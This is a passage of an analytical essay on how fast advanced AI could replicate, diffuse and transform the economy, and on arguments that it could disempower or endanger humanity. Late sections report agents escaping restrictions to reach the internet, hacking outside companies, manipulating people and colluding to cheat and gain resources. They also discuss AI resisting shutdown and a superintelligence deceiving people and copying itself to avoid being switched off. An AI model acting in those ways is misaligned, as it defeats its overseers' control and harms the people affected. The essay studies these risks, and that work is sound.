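
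Shulman acknowledged that copies diverge once they have different experiences. Whether present AI models would stay loyal to their copies is a separate question that depends on the goals they learned in training. Two copies that are each trained to please their own user may work against each other, for example if those users are on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

### How ability passes between developers

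The number of capable agents also depends on how many organisations can run them. A developer that keeps an agent's parameters secret controls how many copies exist, unless someone steals the parameters. Once the developer publishes them, it cannot take them back, and anyone with the hardware can run copies of the agent, modify it and remove its safeguards. A sufficiently capable agent might also copy itself to other computers without human permission, though it would still need suitable hardware to run on.

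Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without access to the first model's parameters. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. This can be much cheaper than the original training, because the answers contain some of what the stronger model learned by trial and error. But the weaker model learns only what the questions cover, and it may pick up the stronger model's mistakes.

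In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

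Developers can also rediscover a method. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing how it was trained. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Knowing that an approach works saves rivals years of trying ones that don't. Outsiders often cannot tell how much of a success like this came from rediscovery and how much from distillation.

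The best open-weight models are now several months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the lag on its Capabilities Index had averaged four months since January. In October it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

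The best open-weight models still need expensive hardware, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from at most a year earlier. If this continues, hobbyists will be able to do at home what the leading companies could do about a year before. The same delay could matter much more during a takeoff. If AI research went ten times as fast, a developer six months behind would be behind by five years of progress at today's pace.

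## How quickly do people and firms put it to use?

A firm could rent a thousand copies of a capable agent immediately but gain nothing from them until someone works out which tasks suit them, gives them access to the right records and decides who checks the results. Premise 5 is that people and firms can do all this quickly.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the main case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI a "normal" technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

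They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion may require firms, habits and laws to change. Narayanan's World Bank slides, which have the same title as the essay, use software as an example. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and society will have adapted fully once software is extremely personalised. A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first stage.

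Where mistakes can do serious harm, checking that a product is safe takes a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of AI to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, usually a simple regression. More complex models are harder to test. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases that doctors were already treating.

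In less dangerous work, the main limit is how fast people and organisations change. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so developers may have to adapt a product to each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules restrict how much information they can pool. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that were not causing the delay, because earlier software had already sped up the easy parts. In competitive fields, the gains may also cancel out. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, the judge has more to read and neither side gains an advantage.

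Their position has shifted somewhat. In the original essay, they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, though they admitted in the guide that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as his example. He still thought nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

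In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will measure both self-improvement and the obstacles to using AI. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They go further than many sceptics by asking whether the trials themselves could be made faster, perhaps with more testing in simulation.

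### The electric motor

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David described in a 1990 article. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published in Faster, Please!, repeats some of his figures. Twenty years after Thomas Edison patented the light bulb, only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories.

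In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often kept this system and used each motor to turn one section of shaft, which drove a group of machines. The big gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on one floor, in a lighter building whose walls no longer had to support the shafts. They could also change the equipment in one department without shutting down the whole plant.

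*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. In the 1920s it grew by more than 5 per cent a year, and it improved in almost every branch of industry.

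Not all the causes of the delay apply to AI. The old factories still worked, so it did not pay to scrap them, and electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright also attribute part of the surge to the end of mass immigration from Europe and to real industrial wages that were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Firms can adopt AI without waiting for their buildings to wear out, but their managers may still need time to rethink how the work is organised.

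Other technologies also spread slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covered 31 technologies, including newer ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. Both averages include poor countries and nineteenth-century inventions, and both studies found that the lags have shortened over time.

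A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. A chatbot can reach much of the world on the day it is released, but we can infer little from that about how long people will take to use it well.

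### Why agents might spread faster

The best-known reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over its own research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists and train its doctors. But doctors can consult a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

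Narayanan and Kapoor read similar figures differently. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for things like transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent is so big that the surveys must have used different questions or sampled different doctors. Neither figure shows how often doctors changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer.

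The AI Futures Project's better argument is that general AI fits into work that already exists. A lawyer can give a task to a model much as she would to a paralegal. An agent that operates a computer through its screen and keyboard can use the software a firm already has. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, the agent can also help with its own installation by reading the manuals and writing the code that connects two databases.

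So far, AI companies have needed people to do much of the work of putting AI to use. OpenAI employs engineers who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and even individual farmers, use its models. An agent that forgets what it learned last month would also struggle to learn what a firm has never written down. But both obstacles are weaknesses of current agents, and better ones might overcome them.

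Replacing a paralegal with a model resembles the first use of electricity in factories, when owners attached a motor to the shafts that a steam engine had turned. This kind of replacement is quick because nothing else has to change, but it may bring little gain for the same reason. A law firm might need to reorganise how it takes on, checks and charges for cases before it saw a large improvement. AI could therefore spread through existing jobs within a few years and still take much longer to transform them. Competition could speed up that transformation if new firms built around AI agents took customers from the old ones, as new electric factories outproduced the old steam-driven ones.

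The AI Futures Project also says that AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than other adopters. AI companies are lightly regulated, have expert staff and have a strong motive to use each new model immediately. A takeoff could therefore happen inside these companies, as Yudkowsky expects, while most offices carried on as before. This makes slow diffusion in the wider economy a good argument against premise 5 but a much weaker one against premise 3. The project accepts that adoption would be harder in factories, which would need robots and new equipment, but it expects AI to help with that too.

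### What would tell the two views apart

Both sides expect impressive models, so another one would not settle this disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 nor any breakthrough that might come the next day should affect whether people agree with them.

The time between a new ability and its productive use would be better evidence. On the normal-technology view, this lag should stay long even as models improve, because people still need years to train and reorganise. On the opposing view, it should shrink as agents take over more of the installation, checking and training. To measure the lag, researchers could track hours of use, finished output, and how much work people delegate without checking every step, instead of counting accounts.

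Comparing young firms with old ones would also help. If start-ups that never had the old routines get far more out of the same models, then those routines are holding the old firms back, and competition may remove the obstacle. If the start-ups run into the same limits, the obstacle is probably something else, such as regulation, customers' habits or the models' unreliability.

*Lab vs. Life*, by Second Thoughts, contrasts *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence develops mostly inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that progress depends on repeated feedback from real-world use. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research suggests that at least one laboratory can put new models to work quickly. A further test is whether research there keeps accelerating while the rest of the economy hardly changes. If that happened, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy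 but wrong about what matters most for a takeoff.

### Trying it, using it weekly and relying on it

More than a billion people now use AI, but that figure includes someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming separated several levels of use in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024:

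| Level of use | Result |
|---|---|
| Used generative AI | About 40 per cent of adults |
| Used it for work in the previous week | About a quarter of workers |
| Used it every working day | About a tenth of workers |
| Working time spent with it | 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all hours |

They estimated that this use could raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, assuming that people get 25 per cent more done in the 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours they spend with AI. A later round of the survey, in August 2025, found that about 55 per cent of adults used AI and that 5.7 per cent of working hours were spent using it.

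Bick and colleagues called this faster than the spread of personal computers, which only 20 per cent of adults used three years after the first mass-market model. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that people who bought a computer probably used it for many more hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Both objections are fair, because hours are a reasonable guide to how much routine work AI does but don't reflect the importance of a single decision that a minister makes on a chatbot's advice.

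ChatGPT's growth has also been less steady than either side tends to suggest. It reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as a record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, once it had run out of curious early adopters. Growth then sped up again. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), counted 700 million weekly users by July 2025, sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. More than 70 per cent of the messages had nothing to do with work.

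People can also have access to a better model and not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example that almost a year after OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to reason. Within days, Sam Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent. The example is good evidence that access differs from use, but the rise shows that a change to the product can remove a barrier to use almost at once.

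Relying on AI is harder to measure than using it. People rely on it if their work would stop or get noticeably worse without it. The nearest available measure is how often people hand over a whole task. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, uses software to match anonymised Claude conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. In the first report, 37 per cent of conversations were about computing and mathematical work. In about 36 per cent of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but in only about 4 per cent had they used it for three-quarters.

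In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of businesses' use of Claude through its programming interface, which connects it directly to their own software, involved delegating a task rather than working through it with Claude. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, who write an unusual amount of code. They also count conversations rather than workers, so a student's exercise in contract law looks much like a lawyer's paid work.

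Most people's daily lives have changed less than one might expect from these numbers. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". He thinks the revolution could take a century, and that most people have so far gained no obvious new goods from it. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk given to historians, describes people's adoption of generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

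### How many firms use it?

Estimates for businesses vary even more. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) cites the Stanford University AI Index figure that 88 per cent of organisations used AI in 2025. Gordon reports in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026) that almost 90 per cent of companies use AI but only 6 per cent see results, and blames how they are organised.

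The 6 per cent is probably not as bad as it sounds. The consulting firm McKinsey reported nearly the same two figures in *The State of AI in 2025*. In its survey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. About 6 per cent counted as "high performers", which meant crediting AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and reporting significant value from it. But 39 per cent reported at least some effect on operating profit.

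The US Census Bureau surveys a large representative sample of firms, most of them small. In mid-2025, only about 9 per cent said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, up from about 4 per cent in late 2023. When the bureau broadened the question in late 2025 to cover any business function, the figure was about 18 per cent. A firm whose bookkeeper sometimes asks a chatbot about tax could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The Census figure is the better guide to how many firms use AI, and McKinsey's is more informative about large companies, which employ a large share of workers.

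### More code, a little more software

AI should change output first in programming, because the models are good at it, the work is already digital and programmers like new tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

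The result is striking, but the company had made output a target, and developers can meet such a target partly by splitting one large change into two small ones. Counting reversals also misses any fault that nobody noticed or thought worth undoing. The study does show that a large organisation can quickly change how it works when its managers insist.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that examined software releases and downloads as well as coding. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release.

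Some of the extra code may have made the releases better, which would not show up in a count of releases. But somebody also has to decide what to build, review and test it, and persuade people to use it. Agents might soon do the reviewing and testing. They cannot as easily create more users with time to try new apps, so the weak growth in downloads is harder to dismiss as temporary. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, even in the industry best prepared for AI.

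### What has happened to jobs?

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found early signs of job losses in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The drop was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do them.

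AI explains this pattern well, because young workers are more likely to do the textbook parts of a job, while experienced ones have the tacit knowledge that models lack. But technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for anything that affected everyone in a firm equally, but a firm that needs to save money may stop hiring beginners before it dismisses anyone. The decline also began when few firms had used the new models for long.

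Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that large language models had almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark, with estimates precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 1 per cent. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to the technology, including teaching, journalism and programming. Adoption was common, and many employers encouraged it. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time on average, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week.

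The two findings can both be true, because an employer can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay of its existing staff. Denmark's labour market also differs from America's, and the Danish data ended in 2024. Neither study covers the agents of 2026, which can carry out much longer tasks than the chatbots people were using then. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that copywriters and translators had already lost a substantial number of jobs by early 2025, but regard such occupations as exceptions.

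### Driverless cars

Machines that act in the physical world spread more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driverless cars, which took more than two decades to develop, with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that taught itself chess in a few hours. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so the problem may be that machines learn inefficiently, not that learning in the physical world has to be slow.

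That may be right about learning to drive, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock worked out how long this could take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is

e^(−*rn*)

To be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as people, a company must drive it so far without a death that a car only as safe as people would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. That takes about 3/*r* miles, where *r* is the number of deaths per mile with human drivers, or 275 million miles. Even a perfect driver would have to cover that distance, so better software would not shorten the test. Injuries are more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner.

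Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and its cars now give more than half a million rides a week, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. But California barred them from freeways in November 2026. The reasons included a construction closure and one car's attempt to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

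Waymo's cars have the same faults, as copies of an AI model do, so regulators have a reason to restrict the whole fleet. The same repair can also fix every car. Waymo's rival Cruise lost its licence to operate and then shut down, which Narayanan and Kapoor take as evidence that markets and regulators reward safety. But Kapoor and colleagues also cite driverless cars as a technology that people resist even though it is safer than human drivers.

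### Deliberate brakes

Companies and governments can also slow diffusion on purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The programme, called Project Glasswing, let those organisations repair their software first. About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

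A developer that holds back a model can still use it internally. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what AI can do and what outsiders can see it do. If the internal models speed up AI research, withholding them from the public would not slow a takeoff much.

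In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced restrictions on both the development and release of models. The company has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. The company is continuing smaller-scale research.

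The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and other companies have not agreed to wait. The delay may still help with security, which was one of Amodei's stated reasons for it.

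Laws could impose longer delays, and on every company at once. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would go:

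- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

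Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Agents got much better at paid freelance projects in less time than that, so the act might end up governing models very different from the ones its drafters had in mind.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go further. The bill, which has not passed, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that it would cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would directly limit takeoff, while firms could keep adopting existing models.

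## What could a rapid spread do to people?

In the worst case that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, AGI spreads quickly, nobody controls it, and its goals are incompatible with human survival. Other writers expect people to lose power more slowly, without any machine rebelling. The possible benefits are also very large, and Bostrom has argued that they could justify a high risk.

### From intelligence to catastrophe

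Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests, mines and hunting. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Humans gained this power because they were better at planning and cooperating and wanted the land for other things, not because they hated gorillas.

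The comparison suggests that a more intelligent group can end up deciding what happens to a less intelligent one. The argument for catastrophe needs more than that:

1. A superintelligence could gain more power than all of humanity.
2. Its intelligence would not guarantee that it had good goals.
3. Whatever its goals, it would probably try to survive and to acquire resources.
4. Its developers might fail to give it goals that match human interests.
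5. People might be unable to correct it once they noticed.

If all five claims are true of some machine, it could displace humanity, perhaps without any interest in harming anyone.

The claim that intelligence does not guarantee good goals rests on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a chess program searches for the moves that score best. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program searches just as well for the quickest ways to lose. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Melanie Mitchell's opposite view, that a superintelligent system would care about human values. But a system can understand a value without acting on it, just as a swindler can understand honesty and still cheat people.

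In 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the orthogonality thesis it means skill at reaching a given goal, while in the prediction of superintelligence it means general intelligence, which might include the ability to question one's goals and reject them. Even if a machine had that ability, it would have to judge its goals by values it already has, and nothing guarantees that it would arrive at human morality.

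The thesis is only about what is possible and does not imply that all goals are equally likely. A model trained on human writing and rewarded for helping people seems far more likely to have roughly human values than a program picked at random.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More money, more computing power and better reasoning also help with nearly every goal, and an agent that let people change its goal would be less likely to achieve its current one. A mistake in the goal could therefore be hard to correct. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate such mistakes with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

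### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger version

The conclusion of this argument is that a superintelligence could have the wrong goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would almost certainly have them, and that everyone would die as a result.

Their main reason is that developers train AI systems rather than design them, and nobody can read a trained system's parameters to find out what it aims at. Human evolution shows how far the result can differ from the target. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, but it gave them a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy. The two led to the same behaviour until people invented sweeteners without calories. An AI might likewise be helpful throughout its training and turn out to prefer something else once it has options its developers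 never tested.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity would get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can test a superintelligence safely only while it is too weak to take over. If their methods fail once it is strong enough, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers cannot repair after launch.

The book's argument that humanity would lose does not require predicting how. An ordinary chess player can be confident of losing to the best program without knowing which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to die mostly as a side effect of the machines using the Earth's energy and materials for something else. They want an international ban on advanced AI research and on the large computing centres it needs.

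The comparison with evolution has an important weakness, because developers can question a model, examine its internal workings and start again after a bad result, while natural selection could do none of this with people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also calls it far from certain that misaligned machines would kill everyone. A superintelligence might need very few of its resources to keep humans alive, so even a slight concern for them could be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think the risk is serious, but their near-certainty is much harder to defend.

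### Why speed matters

Developers correct a fault by noticing the faulty behavior, finding its cause and retraining the system. If this took six months, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 7 points in the meantime at the recent pace. If progress were ten times as fast, the score would rise by about 70 points, far more than the 44 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. By the time the developers had repaired the system, they would be using much more capable ones, in which the same fault might be harder to detect.

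A fault that is rare in one copy of a model can occur often when many copies are running. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, one copy holding 100 conversations a day would do it about once in 27 years, and a million copies working at the same rate would together do it about 100 times a day.

Governments and courts usually act after they have seen some harm, and then need months or years to agree on a response. The slower AI spreads, the more chances they have to learn from small accidents before a large one.

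A fast takeoff could also put one project far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its owner take control of the world. In his 2026 paper, he estimates that today's front-runner leads by a few months and says it is unclear who that is. Such a lead would matter much more if a month of research achieved what now takes a year. A company or government with an obedient superintelligence could also use it to seize power, and everyone else's fate would then depend on its owners' goals.

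### Losing power without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any sudden takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to run. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so even people who cannot vote have some power through their ability to strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.

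AI could weaken that power gradually, through decisions that are each sensible on their own. For example, an accountancy firm replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so it has less reason to care what the former accountants want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often neglect their citizens because they do not need their taxes. The AI companies use their profits to lobby for rules that make further replacement easier. People may end up unable to change course even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks.

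Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found the oil and has remained one. People would likewise enter an AI economy with votes and property, and AI advisers could warn them of what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would penalise any firm or country that held back, and that rights are hard to keep without the power to defend them. Institutions would have a better chance of adapting if the change took fifty years than if it took five.

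This danger depends on diffusion, while a sudden takeover depends more on takeoff and replication, so evidence against one danger is not always evidence against the other. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that today's agents are too unreliable to take over, but that most ways of making them reliable involve reorganizing human work around them. He worries more about this reorganization of work than about an AI rebellion. Employment data so far show at most the beginnings of such a change.

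### Is intelligence the same as power?

The cleverest people seldom run countries, and a machine would need electricity, chips and someone to maintain them. Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular objection of this kind, which they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It holds that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine:

- They could decide not to build it, as the psychologist Steven Pinker recommends.
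- They could refuse to give it control of weapons or of the resources it runs on.
- They could keep the economy from becoming fully automatic. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that until then a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.
- They could switch it off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not simply notice the danger and do this.

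Swoboda and colleagues think people would have little chance of stopping a superintelligence once it exists. By definition, it would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, deceive people, hack into military networks and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They think deciding not to build it is more promising, but this requires developers to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, which employs one of the paper's authors, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Anthropic's recent delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down, but Anthropic is acting alone and the delay is only a few weeks long.

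Part of this reply is true only by definition. If "superintelligence" means something that can outwit everyone at everything, it could outwit the people guarding the off switch. Whether a real machine would get that far while it still depended on human workers is a separate question.

The gorilla comparison also supports the critics to some extent, because intelligence alone did not make humans powerful. One unarmed person is no match for a gorilla, and humans became powerful through numbers, tools and knowledge built up over many thousands of years. But machines would start with human knowledge, could become numerous almost at once, and could pay or persuade people to do physical work for them. Intelligence can therefore be used to acquire power, and the critics hope this would happen slowly enough for people to notice.

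Another popular objection bears less on whether the danger is real. It is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, misuse and bad regulation, so people should work on those. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every accident counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help people decide what to do. Working out which failings matter most may itself require studying the extreme cases.

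The other objection is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if warnings about extinction do distract people, they may still be true.

### Would the machines have goals?

Instrumental convergence applies to agents, because a system that only answers questions gains nothing from staying switched on. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that AI could provide superhuman services through many separate systems, each with a limited task, so nobody would need to build a single agent with its own goals. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out in 2022 that an agent, like most people, can have goals without pursuing any of them to the extreme.

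Developers have a commercial reason to build agents anyway, because customers will pay more for a system that finishes a job than for one that gives advice. But an agent that works on a program for a day and then stops is very different from one that makes plans for the next ten years.

Amodei has another reason to be sceptical of instrumental convergence. He says people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about these systems turn out to be wrong. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, replies in *Full speed ahead!* that if Amodei's experience gives him a reason to expect a better outcome, he should explain that reason.

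Some evidence came in the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May and reached the internet, and that agents were hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Yudkowsky and his coauthors also cite the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who described groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training afterwards to improve safety.

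Companies and critics interpret these events differently. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, but later walked that statement back. Both explanations could be partly right. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent with an ordinary task will seek more access if it can, because access helps with almost any task, and a misconfiguration can give it the opportunity. The incidents are good evidence of this tendency but weak evidence that an agent would develop a lasting plan to displace humanity.

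### Multiplying the premises

An argument with many steps can fail at any of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written in 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI agents that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
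| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
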